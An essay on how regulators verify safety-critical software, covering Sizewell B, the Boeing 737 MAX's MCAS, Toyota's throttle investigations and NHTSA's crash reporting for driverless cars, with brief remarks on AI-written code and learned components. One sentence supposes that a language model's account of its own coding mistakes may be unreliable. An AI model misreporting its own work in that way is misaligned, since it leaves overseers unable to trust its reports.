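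Critics at the time worried about both safety and cost. The British Computer Society, a professional body, wrote an open letter suggesting how Nuclear Electric and the NII could reassure it about the program. According to Hansard (1993), the NII replied that the letter raised no safety issues it was not already dealing with. Welbourne advised caution about choosing computers for reactor protection at all, because nobody could predict what approval would cost. He thought the American approach was simpler. In the United States, an independent contractor could decide whether to analyse all of the code or only samples.

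Littlewood and colleagues agreed that demonstrating safety had often been difficult and expensive. They recommended reviewing how the British nuclear industry organised independent assessment, and suggested looking at the US aircraft industry, where the FAA lets designated engineers make some approval findings on its behalf.

I still think the Sizewell assessment was justified, because without it Nuclear Electric would have had little to rely on besides tests and Westinghouse's assurances. But the case for repeating it at the same cost is weak until someone publishes the faults it found.

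### What gave the regulator its power

According to Hansard's *Sizewell B*, a minister told Parliament that the NII would not consent to the software's operation until Nuclear Electric had made an acceptable safety case. The NII did not run the plant, so refusing consent would not have shut down its own service. The FAA is not independent of SMART in this way. Nuclear Electric had a nearly finished power station that it could not use without approval, so it had a strong reason to pay for the checks.

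It also helped that the program was small and rarely changed. Engineers could spend years checking one version without the developers replacing it halfway through.

The checks depended on specialists, and regulators did not always have them. Shape of Code recounts its author's attempt to sell an analysis tool to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1996. Officials wanted an inspector who knew nothing about software development to be able to run the tool at a reactor site and understand its output. This is one salesman's recollection, but no tool could have made such an inspector competent to judge the Sizewell code.

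Britain still uses the method. In 2020 the engineering company Atkins won the job of checking the protection software for two new reactors at Hinkley Point C, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Atkins to verify the safety of reactor protection software* (2020). Atkins must finish before the reactors are loaded with nuclear fuel. It said this would be the largest formal proof yet done with MALPAS, which it alone has the right to use.

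### The two-part test

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which now regulates nuclear safety in Britain, asks for much the same work in a general two-part test. Its *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023) sets out the test for inspectors.

**Production excellence** concerns how the developer made the system. The licensee, the company licensed to run the site, must show that the developer followed accepted standards, managed quality properly and tested every function. People who did not specify or design the system must check it against its specification. If the developer's process had weaknesses, the licensee must compensate with extra work aimed at them.

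For **independent confidence-building**, a team independent of the suppliers checks the finished software completely, preferably with different methods from the developer's, and assesses the testing. If the team finds a significant number of faults, the licensee must correct them, search the production process for the cause, look for similar errors elsewhere and repeat enough of the independent checks to restore confidence.

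Without a robust justification, ONR generally won't accept a claim that a computer-based system fails less often than about three times in ten demands. A licensee can use the two-part test to justify a lower failure rate, down to one in 10,000 demands. Supporting that lowest rate with 99% confidence through testing takes about 46,000 tests without a failure. Where ONR requires different kinds of systems for the most important safety functions, and one of them uses a computer, at least one other should not use one.

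ONR is rewriting the principles behind the test. Its July 2026 draft, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026), keeps both parts but shortens them. The existing principles call for an independent team to check the final software completely, while the draft's principle on programmable systems calls for independent assessment whose extent varies with the reliability claimed. This may only be a simplification, since the detailed guide can keep the stricter wording, but that guide is also due for review in December 2026. The consultation closed in September, and the Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules* (2026) gives December as the expected date for the final principles.

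### AI in nuclear safety

ONR has no separate standard for AI, and states in its paper on AI regulation that AI is subject to the same regulatory principles as any other technology. It has also issued joint principles on AI with its American and Canadian counterparts. ONR has tested two AI applications with industry in a regulatory sandbox, a trial outside the formal approval process, but its *Regulatory sandboxing* stresses that the results are not a formal regulatory position.

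In March 2026, ONR published two more detailed research reports, which the safety consultancy Adelard helped develop. In one, a route map, ONR (2026) suggests a framework for assessing AI systems and a programme of further work. The route map relates the risk of using a system to its autonomy and the consequences of failure. In the other, ONR (2026) proposes levels of autonomy and lists factors that affect how much human oversight a system needs.

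The draft principles also cover AI that helps write a safety case. The case's owner should check that the AI's contribution is fit for purpose and tell readers where AI has substantially influenced the content or analysis. ONR itself planned to use AI in drafting the new principles (ONR, 2025).

AI-written code could, in principle, pass the two-part test. MALPAS can analyse a program whoever wrote it, and the independent team has to check all of the code anyway. Production excellence would be harder to show. If the team found many faults, the licensee would have to explain how they arose and where else they might be, but a language model's account of its own mistakes may not be reliable.

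A learned component would be much harder to check. Suppose a network took readings from hundreds of sensors and issued a shutdown vote when it detected the early signs of an accident. MALPAS might show that every output depended on every input, which would be of almost no use to an engineer. Proving the network correct would require a specification of those signs, and developers usually train a network because they can't write one.

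Testing could still support a limited reliability claim, whatever is inside the system. About 460 tests without a failure would give 99% confidence that it fails in at most one of every 100 demands on average. But the tests have to resemble real demands, and serious reactor accidents are too rare to supply many examples. Most tests would come from simulators, and the network might respond to some quirk of the simulator that a real accident lacks. ONR also expects the case for software to rest mainly on non-statistical methods.

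A learned component could therefore probably support a modest reliability claim, for example as an extra warning system beside conventional protection. It is hard to see how such a component could support a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands as a reactor's main protection, unless it were small enough for a complete proof.

AI may be more useful to the checkers, because a model could draft the proofs that take analysts so long. ONR requires especially thorough evidence for new and unproven checking techniques, so a licensee would first have to show that the method works. It could, for example, plant faults in an old reactor program and compare the model's results with those of a conventional MALPAS team.

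## The Boeing 737 MAX and certification delegated to the manufacturer

In 1998 British government advisers suggested that the nuclear industry look at the FAA's practice of delegating approval findings to a manufacturer's own engineers. Twenty years later, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing all 346 people on board. On both flights, conventional software repeatedly pushed the nose down. The FAA had approved that software without fully understanding it.

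### Who makes the findings

American law allows the FAA to delegate testing, inspection and the issuing of certificates to qualified private individuals. At Boeing, a unit of the company's own employees does this work under an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). According to View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a post on a travel blog, the unit's members legally represent the FAA, but Boeing pays them. Boeing's other engineers design and test the aircraft and give their data to the unit, which decides whether the data show that the design meets the regulations. The FAA chooses which of these decisions to delegate, makes the rest itself and audits the unit.

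The FAA delegates mainly because it is small. The blog estimates that the FAA has about 400 certification engineers, while Boeing has at least 40,000 engineers of all kinds. Boeing's engineers also know the most about a new Boeing design because they created it.

After the second crash, the FAA asked specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to examine how it had certified the MAX's flight controls. Their findings appear in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The team doubted that the FAA had enough people to supervise delegated work, though it did not object to delegation itself, which most aviation authorities use. Boeing's unit for this work had about 1,500 members. The FAA office that oversaw them had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, or one engineer for every 62 Boeing representatives. Those engineers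 covered five aircraft programmes and also had to make the certification findings that the FAA had not delegated.

The FAA first delegated acceptance of about 40% of the project's certification plans to Boeing's unit, and later delegated more. It initially kept the safety documents related to the software involved in the crashes, but later delegated those too.

Boeing's procedures also made it harder for unit members to talk to the FAA. A member with a problem had to try to solve it inside the unit first. Members could contact an FAA engineer to clarify a technical method, but then had to summarize the conversation for the unit. The FAA had interviewed members and made a formal finding about undue pressure on them.

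### How MCAS grew

The angle of attack is the angle between an aircraft's wing and the oncoming air. If it gets too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. With its new engines and other changes, the MAX might not have met the FAA's handling requirements in steep, high-speed turns without help from software. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to the flight control computer. When the angle of attack rose too far, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

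During flight tests, Boeing found that the aircraft also behaved unacceptably near a stall at low speed, so it extended MCAS to cover those conditions. Slow air exerts less force on the tail, so the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect. The Joint Authorities Technical Review traced the change through successive versions of the software's requirements.

| Version | What changed | Safety analysis |
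|---|---|---|
| Revision C | MCAS works only at high speed | Boeing analyses the effects of failures |
| Revision D | Boeing adds low-speed values | The team found no new analysis |
| Revision E | The FAA certifies the aircraft with this version | The team found no new analysis |

Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case, so it saw no need to revise its assessment.

MCAS also relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. Boeing rated the loss of MCAS as a minor failure and a false activation as hazardous, one level below catastrophic. The software could easily have compared the two sensors and switched MCAS off when they disagreed, which by these ratings would have replaced a hazardous failure with a minor one. According to a later official investigation quoted in FlyerTalk's *DOT Inspector General Report Highlights 737 MAX Problems*, Boeing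 used a single sensor because its analysis did not rate the risk as catastrophic.

The probability of a hazardous failure could be no more than one in 10 million. To meet this limit, Boeing assumed a one in a thousand chance that the aircraft would be in a certain part of its range of speeds and manoeuvres, and multiplied this by the chance of a system failure. The system itself could then fail with a probability of up to one in 10,000. The review team objected that the FAA guidance behind the one in a thousand figure was meant for choosing flight tests. The figure seems especially unsuitable for sensor faults, since a false reading can trigger MCAS in ordinary flight.

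Boeing also relied on pilots to correct a false activation of MCAS, and assumed they would react to a runaway stabiliser within four seconds. In a related test, Boeing showed that the aircraft was controllable with the stabiliser 0.6 degrees out of position, which is how far the pilots' electric controls would move it in three seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser faster, at 0.27 degrees a second, and would move it 1.08 degrees in four seconds, nearly twice as far as in the test.

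Boeing also concluded that several false activations were no worse than one, because the crew would return the stabiliser to its proper position each time. But if MCAS moved it 2 degrees each time and the pilots, distracted by alarms, moved it back only 1.5 (both figures are invented), it would be 2 degrees out of position after the fourth correction, and a fifth activation would make that 4.

### The two crashes

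On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on Lion Air flight 610 from Jakarta, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing 189 people. The same fault had occurred on the aircraft's previous flight. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit on that flight had told the crew to cut the electric power to the stabiliser. The captain's log entry did not mention this, so the next crew did not know. On 10 March 2019, another false reading triggered MCAS four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157.

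MCAS received a high reading and moved the stabiliser, as its detailed requirements specified. The tests in DO-178C, the aviation software standard, would have confirmed that behaviour, and a higher assurance level would mainly have meant more thorough checks of the same flawed requirements. The House report has a section titled "MCAS Did Not Meet Its Own Design Requirements". That can also be true, because software can meet every detailed requirement and still defeat the broader purpose behind them.

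### What the FAA was told

Courthouse News reported that FAA staff involved in flight tests told investigators they knew MCAS had been revised, but the certification engineers and the officials who approved pilot training said they did not. The investigators worked for the inspector general of the Transportation Department, the FAA's parent department. The timeline from the Department of Transportation OIG (2020) made no recommendations. According to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020), Boeing had not submitted certification documents on the changes to MCAS, including the large increase in its power to lower the nose.

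The documents the FAA did receive were hard to use. The MAX was an amended version of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967, and many of its certification papers were revisions of papers for the previous 737. The description of MCAS was therefore scattered across several documents. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that an FAA engineer reading them would not have learned which signals MCAS used or how far it could move the stabiliser. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard analysis, too late to influence the design, and Boeing kept the important assumptions in internal papers.

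Boeing also removed the description of MCAS from the draft flight crew manual. As a result, the FAA board that decided how much training pilots needed did not fully know about the function.

### Where the inquiries agree and differ

All three official inquiries found that the FAA had a poor understanding of MCAS and that its oversight of Boeing was too weak. They also found little reason to doubt that the FAA had broadly followed its established process. The House committee took this as evidence that the process itself was flawed, since an aircraft model that complied with the rules had crashed twice in less than five months.

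The reviews differ most on why the FAA was so poorly informed. The joint team pointed to fragmented documents, limited FAA involvement and poor communication. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, in a report written by Democratic staff, accused Boeing's management of a lack of transparency and the FAA of "grossly insufficient oversight". It blamed that poor oversight on regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the company it regulates. In a statement carried by AJOT, the committee's two senior Republicans on aviation stressed instead that the FAA had followed its process and that both it and Boeing needed to re-examine their assumptions.

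Some evidence supports the harsher view. DeFazio and Larsen, the Democrats who led the House investigation, described a Boeing document containing a plan to present MCAS as an addition to Speed Trim, an older function, which would have made MCAS look less new. An authorised representative, a Boeing employee who acted for the FAA, was involved in the plan. But Boeing's engineers may have sincerely thought that MCAS was familiar, since the company had already used a version of it on a military tanker. The joint team disagreed because the MAX version worked so differently.

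In its 2021 audit, the Department of Transportation OIG found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that it had still not begun to focus its oversight on the greatest risks. The OIG also found that the structure of Boeing's unit did not make its members independent enough.

Shepardson (2021) reported that the FAA accepted all 14 of the audit's recommendations and said it had already made substantial progress on reforms. Boeing said it had made significant changes to its safety practices and was introducing a company-wide safety management system (quoted in Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*). The FAA and Boeing had earlier maintained that the certification complied with FAA regulations.

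### The 2020 law and the return of authority

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA now approves new members of an ODA unit, and must check a manufacturer's assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates findings on critical design features. According to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*, the law also allows larger fines for unduly pressuring unit members.

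The Act also set up a panel to review how manufacturers use delegation. The panel interviewed more than 250 people at Boeing and read over 4,000 pages of its documents. Its report, which the FAA published, describes a gap between senior managers and other employees over safety culture. Some unit members doubted that Boeing's reporting systems would protect people who raised concerns, and that distrust limits how much legal protection can help them.

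Two of the inspector general's 14 recommendations were still open in mid-2026. One was for the FAA to update its rule for certifying changed versions of old aircraft, which had let Boeing leave much of the MAX unexamined. The other concerned the group that assesses how pilots will operate and train for an aircraft. Both matter because MCAS exposed weaknesses in these areas.

The FAA withdrew only part of Boeing's delegation. In November 2019, it took back the power to issue airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787 because of production faults. An airworthiness certificate confirms that a finished aircraft matches its approved design and is safe to operate. Inspecting finished aircraft would not have caught the flaw in MCAS, because the flaw was in the approved design.

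The FAA tried to return this power to Boeing in August 2023. View from the Wing reports that the inspector general found no objective criteria behind the attempt, and that the FAA based its case for the 787 on only three inspections. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight, which put the plan on hold.

From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued airworthiness certificates in alternate weeks. The FAA (2026) said the two had produced comparable findings on production quality over eight months, and it let Boeing issue all certificates for new MAX and 787 aircraft from 20 July 2026. The FAA still inspects and audits production. Alternating weeks was a sensible trial and gave the FAA better evidence than it had in 2023, but the announcement included no figures, and Boeing's inspectors knew the FAA was comparing them with its own. The trial also did not test delegated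 design approval, the part of delegation that had failed with MCAS. The FAA renewed Boeing's wider delegation for three years in May 2025, though Boeing still cannot approve the MAX 7 and MAX 10 designs by itself.

### Lacking information and lacking skill

The FAA failed to catch the danger in MCAS before the first crash mainly because it lacked information. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. This is plausible because MCAS was fairly simple. A single accurate page might have been enough to tell an experienced engineer that it relied on one sensor and could repeatedly move the stabiliser a long way, and an engineer who knew this would probably have asked what happened when the sensor failed.

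But the FAA also had very few of the specialists it needed in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. During certification, FAA staff asked whether the MAX's many small changes would together require more pilot training. Boeing replied that there was no precedent for considering them together and that FAA guidance did not require it. The FAA accepted this answer in January 2016.

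The FAA also had much more information after the Lion Air crash, yet it didn't ground the MAX until 135 days later, three days after the second crash. According to an Airliner Watch (2023) article on a later government review, officials said they waited those three days because they needed more detailed data. The same review found that the FAA lacked measurements of how pilots react in abnormal situations. Without them, the FAA could not easily challenge Boeing's assumption that crews would cope.

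The 2020 law mostly addresses missing information. It would help much less if Boeing replaced MCAS with a neural network, because the FAA might be unable to judge the network even with complete access to it. Taking the certification decision back from Boeing would not help either if the only people who could judge the network worked there.

For some learned components, a designer can avoid much of this problem by limiting what the component can do. A few lines of ordinary code could stop a network from moving the stabiliser more than a small amount, or from acting again after a pilot had overridden it. The FAA already has engineers who can check such limits. But this works only if the aircraft is safe without the component. If an aircraft depended on a network to recognise the runway when landing, these limits would not make the network good at recognising it.

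Delegation relies on the manufacturer's knowledge of its product, which could be weaker when AI writes the code. Even at Boeing that knowledge was incomplete. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the MAX's chief project engineer approved MCAS without fully understanding it. If an AI wrote the code and nobody read it closely, Boeing's unit might know little more about it than the FAA does. The FAA could reasonably require every delegated finding on AI-written code to name an engineer who can explain the code and its hazards without asking the model.

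The FAA would still have to decide which findings to keep for itself. Other authorities usually choose items that are critical, new or similar to past problems, but the regulator often relies on the manufacturer to say which items those are. Boeing rated MCAS below catastrophic and considered it neither new nor troublesome, so it would have been a candidate for delegation on all three criteria. Choosing findings at random would avoid relying on the manufacturer's judgment, but if the FAA re-examined one in ten, it would have a 90% chance of missing any particular one.

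For the most critical functions, the FAA could instead require an independent team to check them, as the British regulator did at Sizewell B. Boeing would pay, but the FAA should choose the team, so that the team's members do not depend on Boeing for their next job. AI developers who report on their own models have less outside supervision than Boeing's unit, whose members at least have a legal duty to the FAA.

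## The US road safety regulator, from Toyota's throttles to driverless cars

No US agency approves a car's software before the car goes on sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the federal safety standards, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet them, and NHTSA looks for defects in vehicles already on the road. Unlike the Boeing employees who make approval findings, carmakers' engineers have no legal duty to the regulator.

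NHTSA's standards mostly specify how a car must perform and let the manufacturer choose the design. One, for example, sets how quickly a car must slow down when the driver presses the brake with a given force. *A Case Study of Toyota Unintended Acceleration and Software Safety* (Koopman, 2014) reports that the standards do not cover the usual topics of software safety. Carmakers also do not have to follow their industry's own software guidelines. NHTSA can require a recall when it finds a safety defect, but it usually has to find the defect in a product whose design it has never examined.

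### Why NHTSA called in NASA

In older cars, a cable runs from the accelerator pedal to the throttle, the valve that lets air into the engine. Starting with the 2002 Camry, Toyota replaced the cable with two sensors that measure the pedal's position, a computer that calculates how far the throttle should open, and a motor that opens it. In principle, a software fault could open the throttle when nobody was pressing the pedal.

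On 28 August 2009 a Lexus, made by Toyota, accelerated to more than 100 mph near San Diego. A passenger phoned the emergency services before the car crashed, killing all four occupants. Investigators concluded that the wrong type of floor mat had trapped the accelerator pedal. Toyota recalled millions of vehicles over floor mats and sticking pedals, but complaints multiplied and many people suspected the electronics. NHTSA had been receiving petitions to investigate Toyota's electronic throttle since 2003.

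NHTSA had a sensible reason to doubt the electronic explanation. Many drivers said that their car had surged from a standstill and that the brakes had failed at the same moment. NHTSA knew of no way for the throttle system to disable the brakes, so the most likely explanation was that the driver had pressed the wrong pedal. A National Academies committee later accepted this reasoning in *The Safety Promise and Challenge of Automotive Electronics* (Transportation Research Board, 2012), but it was troubled that NHTSA could not convincingly answer questions about the electronics. In March 2010, NHTSA asked NASA to investigate.

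### Four months with the code

According to NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA)* (2011), Toyota gave the team unrestricted access to its designs and source code. The software study ran from mid-April to mid-August 2010, at first in a Toyota building in Torrance, California. The team used translation software for Japanese text and questioned Toyota's engineers through an interpreter.

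The 2005 Camry's program had more than 280,000 lines. At the effective review rate of 200 lines an hour, one person would need 1,400 hours to read it, so a small team could have finished in four months. NASA relied heavily on tools. Three static analysis programs searched for coding mistakes. A model checker called Spin explored the different orders in which parts of the program could run, looking for any that would make the parts interfere with each other. The engineers also built mathematical models of the throttle functions and compared them with real Camrys.

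The NASA team found two ways in which the electronics could, in theory, open the throttle wide without recording a fault. In one, both pedal sensors would fail in a way that mimicked a real press. NASA had a good argument that such failures were not widespread. Two precisely matched faults should be much rarer than single faults, which the car detects and records, so a large number of double faults would have come with a far larger number of ordinary pedal repairs, and warranty records did not show this.

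In the other scenario, the main processor would malfunction and open the throttle, and its monitoring system would fail to detect the fault. The argument about repairs does not help here, because a software fault can disappear when the driver restarts the car. NASA searched the code for a path that could cause such a malfunction and found none.

Toyota's own tests could not settle the matter either. The company reported 35 million miles of testing from 2005 to 2010, while drivers complained of unintended acceleration about once every 1.4 billion miles. By the 3/p rule, Toyota would have had to drive 4.2 billion miles without an incident, 120 times as far as it reported, to show that its cars surged less often than drivers complained of it.

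NASA reported that, with the tools it used, it had found no software defects that could cause unintended acceleration by themselves, and it considered the electronics an unlikely cause of the serious cases. It added that the absence of proof "does not vindicate the system". Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood was much less cautious in a statement from the U.S. Department of Transportation: "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas."

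Safety Research & Strategies (2011) complained that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for independent experts to determine how the two agencies had reached their conclusions. The group had already published a demonstration of undetected faults in Toyota's pedal sensors.

### The National Academies' advice

NHTSA had also asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, how it should prepare for cars with more electronics. Their 16-member committee thought NHTSA was right to close its Toyota investigation. But it warned that electronic throttles were simple, mature devices compared with what carmakers were about to introduce.

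The Transportation Research Board report made seven recommendations. It said NHTSA should help write industry standards, set up a standing panel of outside experts, and review what its defect investigators would need to deal with electronics. It also said the agency should make sure new cars carry data recorders, and study how drivers use pedals and keyless ignitions. The last two called for a long-term plan and a deadline for finishing it.

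The committee thought it unrealistic for NHTSA to employ every kind of specialist it might need. It also declined to recommend hiring more electronics engineers, because it did not know what work the agency would give them. This was a weak answer to the problem the committee had identified, because a panel of experts can tell a regulator when to worry, but its members will not spend four months in a supplier's office reading code.

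The committee also considered FAA-style oversight of how manufacturers check their designs. It concluded that adopting it would need substantial justification and money, though increasingly autonomous vehicles might one day lead NHTSA to consider it.

### The Oklahoma trial

In September 2007 a 2005 Camry crashed at an Oklahoma highway off-ramp, killing one woman and seriously injuring another. The resulting lawsuit, *Bookout v. Toyota*, in which Toyota blamed the driver, went to trial in October 2013. Of several hundred such cases, it was the first in which a jury heard extensive testimony from experts on this kind of software, according to *Toyota Case* (Yoshida, 2013).

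Michael Barr, a software engineer, testified for the plaintiffs. He recounts in *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (Barr, 2013) that lawyers suing Toyota hired him in 2011 and that he led a team of seven engineers. They had access to the code for about 18 months, under confidentiality agreements and in a secure room in Maryland. His trial slides, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, set out how he thought the throttle could stick open.

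The Camry's main processor ran 24 small programs, called tasks, and the operating system kept a list of them in memory. Barr told the jury that changing a single bit (a 0 or a 1) in that list could stop a task until somebody restarted the car. One task, which he called Task X, calculated how far the throttle should open. If it stopped, the motor would hold the throttle where it was and the pedal would have no effect. Task X also ran all five safety modes that NASA had described, so they would stop working at the same time.

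A separate monitor chip could still detect the problem, but only when the driver started or stopped braking. A driver who was already braking when the task stopped running would have to take their foot completely off the brake for the chip to detect it, which few people would do in a runaway car. In one vehicle test with a set speed of 68 mph, the task's failure made the car accelerate for about 30 seconds, and it passed 90 mph.

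Barr described several ways a bit could change, including electrical faults and software bugs. The Camry set aside 4,096 bytes of memory as a "stack", a store for temporary data, next to the operating system's data. If the stack overflowed, it could overwrite that data. Toyota had told NASA that the program used at most 41% of the stack. Barr calculated 94%, which leaves about 250 bytes, and his figure excluded functions that call themselves, which can use more of the stack.

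He acknowledged that he could not be certain which defect had caused the crash, because restarting the car erased the evidence, but he thought it more likely than not that Task X had stopped running. Toyota's expert replied that no realistic fault explained the crash and that the safety modes would catch any realistic failure.

The jury awarded the plaintiffs $3 million. Toyota settled before the jurors could consider punitive damages, and has continued to deny that its throttle system is flawed.

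### Why two reviews of the same code disagreed

Barr's team had more than four times as much time as NASA's team, and started with NASA's findings. It also had better information, if Barr's account is right.

| | NASA, 2010 | Barr's team, from 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Time with the code | 4 months | About 18 months |
| Who asked for the review | NHTSA | Lawyers suing Toyota |
| Monitor chip's code | Not provided | Reviewed |
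| Hardware protection against changed bits | Told that the main memory had it | Found that it did not |
| Greatest use of the stack | Told 41% | Calculated 94% |

NASA's "unrestricted access" could cover only what Toyota possessed. The supplier Denso had written the code for the monitor chip, and a Toyota witness testified that his company never received it, so Toyota was relying on a safety check whose code it had not read. Britain's air traffic control provider was in a similar position, because it could not repair its flight-planning system without the company that supplied it.

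Barr also says NASA wrongly believed that the program kept a second copy of every critical value to detect changes. NASA's report is inconsistent on this. Its summary describes the throttle control values as protected, but a later chapter says only some of the software's data had a second copy. According to Barr, the target throttle angle did not have one.

The teams also checked different numbers of rules in MISRA C, a set of coding rules for cars. NASA checked only the 35 rules that its tools could easily test and counted 7,134 violations, while Barr checked the full set and counted more than 80,000. Neither count is a good measure of danger. Koopman, who also testified against Toyota, cites Toyota figures for entertainment software that suggest one major bug for every 30 violations. That ratio would predict around 2,700 major bugs from Barr's count. But most of the violations NASA found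 concerned two style habits, so the ratio may not apply to throttle software.

The larger difference was that NASA looked for a defect that would explain the complaints and wanted physical evidence of it, while the Oklahoma jury had to decide what had more likely than not caused one crash. One can accept both NASA's narrow finding and Barr's criticism of the design, but LaHood's statement is hard to defend.

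Barr's evidence that the Camry lacked adequate protection is strong. His evidence that this caused the crash is weaker, because deliberately stopping a software task shows the effect of the failure but not how often it occurs. The plaintiffs also cited 150 feet of skid marks as proof that the driver was braking against an open throttle. In *Automobile Safety-Critical Kit (Bookout v. Toyota Motor transcript)*, Raftery (2013), an engineer who read the transcript, found the discussion of the skid marks very confusing.

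Koopman roughly estimates how often hardware faults occur. About 430,000 Camrys built in one year, each driven an hour a day, run for a total of 157 million hours a year. At 0.2 dangerous faults per million hours for each chip in a car, that is about 31 faults per chip a year across all those cars, some of which the safety modes would catch. An independent laboratory could improve on this estimate by changing bits at random in a running car thousands of times and counting how often the throttle stuck open. If one dangerous fault in a hundred did this (an invented figure, because neither NASA nor Barr reports the real one), it would happen in one of those Camrys about once every three years.

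In March 2014, Toyota agreed to pay $1.2 billion to settle a criminal investigation into its misleading statements about floor mats and sticking pedals. The case, which did not concern software, showed that NHTSA had been depending on a company willing to conceal safety problems.

### Crash reports from driverless cars

A driverless car recognises pedestrians and traffic lights largely through learned components, so a code review like NASA's would miss most of what matters. NHTSA relies instead on reports of what the cars do. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2023) says that before 2021 the agency learned of crashes promptly from only a few sources, and that the information it received varied by manufacturer.

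In June 2021, NHTSA issued Standing General Order 2021-01. The order covers automated driving systems, which drive without human supervision, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which can steer and control speed while a person watches the road. A company must report a serious crash if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it. Serious crashes include those that kill someone, send someone to hospital or involve a pedestrian, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*. Without the 30-second window, a crash could go unreported because the system handed control back just before impact.

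| Version | In effect from | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original | June 2021 | Companies must report serious crashes within a day |
| First amendment | 12 August 2021 | Replaces the original order |
| Second amendment | 15 May 2023 | Adds changes the industry wanted and writes down existing practice |
| Third amendment | 16 June 2025 | Allows five days and drops some reports |

Under the third amendment, companies also no longer have to report a crash that another company has already reported, according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025). The Automotive Service Association, a trade group for repair shops, says driverless-car companies are also exempt from reporting crashes involving less than $1,000 in damage. NHTSA's chief counsel said the wider package of changes would let companies spend less time on unnecessary process.

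The longer deadline probably does little harm, since investigations take months. Losing the reports of minor crashes does more. These crashes are far more common than fatal ones, so they can reveal a fault before it kills anyone. Duplicate reports are a nuisance to write, but a second company's report can show what the first left out.

The order was due to expire in April 2026, and NHTSA planned to propose a permanent rule. In a later paperwork filing, the U.S. Department of Transportation still describes the reporting duty as binding.

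### Cruise, Waymo and Tesla

The order's main weakness is that it relies on companies to report their own crashes. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging.

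California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after the crash. NHTSA could not do the same because it had issued no permit. In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million, and that November it admitted to filing a false report and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine. Losing the permits did far more damage than these payments, which were small for a company on which General Motors had spent billions.

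The time from a warning to a remedy has varied widely.

| Problem | Warning | Remedy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise taxi drags a pedestrian | Crash, October 2023 | Recall, November 2023 | About 5 weeks |
| Waymo taxis hit gates and chains | NHTSA investigation, May 2024 | Update complete, December 2024 | About 7 months |
| Waymo taxis pass stopped school buses | Atlanta incident, September 2025 | Update, November 2025 | About 8 weeks |
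| Tesla drivers rely too much on Autopilot | NHTSA investigation, August 2021 | Recall, December 2023 | 28 months |

A software update does not always solve the problem. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo's taxis kept illegally passing its buses after the company updated their software. In January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot order recalls, opened its own inquiry.

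Tesla's recall covered about two million cars and added warnings to keep drivers attentive. Four months later, NHTSA opened a second investigation into whether the warnings worked, because crashes had continued. In August 2025 it began examining why Tesla had filed some crash reports months late. That October it opened an investigation of nearly 2.9 million Teslas after reports that the company's more advanced system had run red lights and steered into the wrong lane.

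NHTSA has few people for this work. In 2023, the Transportation Department's inspector general found the agency's defects office was missing its own investigation deadlines. In February 2025, NHTSA dismissed about 4% of its staff, including several from the small group that worked on automated vehicles. More left later through buyouts.

### The case for acting after sale

NHTSA's approach has the advantage of speed. Carmakers once had to bring millions of cars into garages to replace a part, but they can now send new software to every car within days. If a company knows the cause, it may fix a dangerous fault before a regulator using the FAA's methods could finish reviewing the change impact analysis.

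Cars in service also produce evidence faster than any test programme can. From 2005 to 2010, Toyota ran 11 million hours of tests on separate parts of its software. By Koopman's figures, one year's production of Camrys would together run for that many hours in 26 days. A regulator that waited for statistical proof before allowing driverless cars on the road would wait for decades, and if the cars turned out to be safer than human drivers, people would die because of the delay.

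But those Camrys left very little evidence of what their software had done. NASA found no way to recover what the program had been doing before an incident, and the 2005 model's crash recorder stored no data from before the event. Driverless cars record much more, but their makers hold the recordings. The order requires companies to report crashes but not the miles their systems have driven, so from the reports alone NHTSA cannot calculate a crash rate or tell whether a software update made the cars safer.

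Each update also makes the earlier miles less relevant. Suppose a company drives two million miles a week and changes its software every month. If no one died in the roughly eight million miles between updates, the 3/p rule could support a claim of fewer than one death per 2.7 million miles. American drivers kill someone about once every 80 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars did better, the company would need about 28 months without a death, and it would have changed the software about 28 times by then.

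## What AI developers report about their own models

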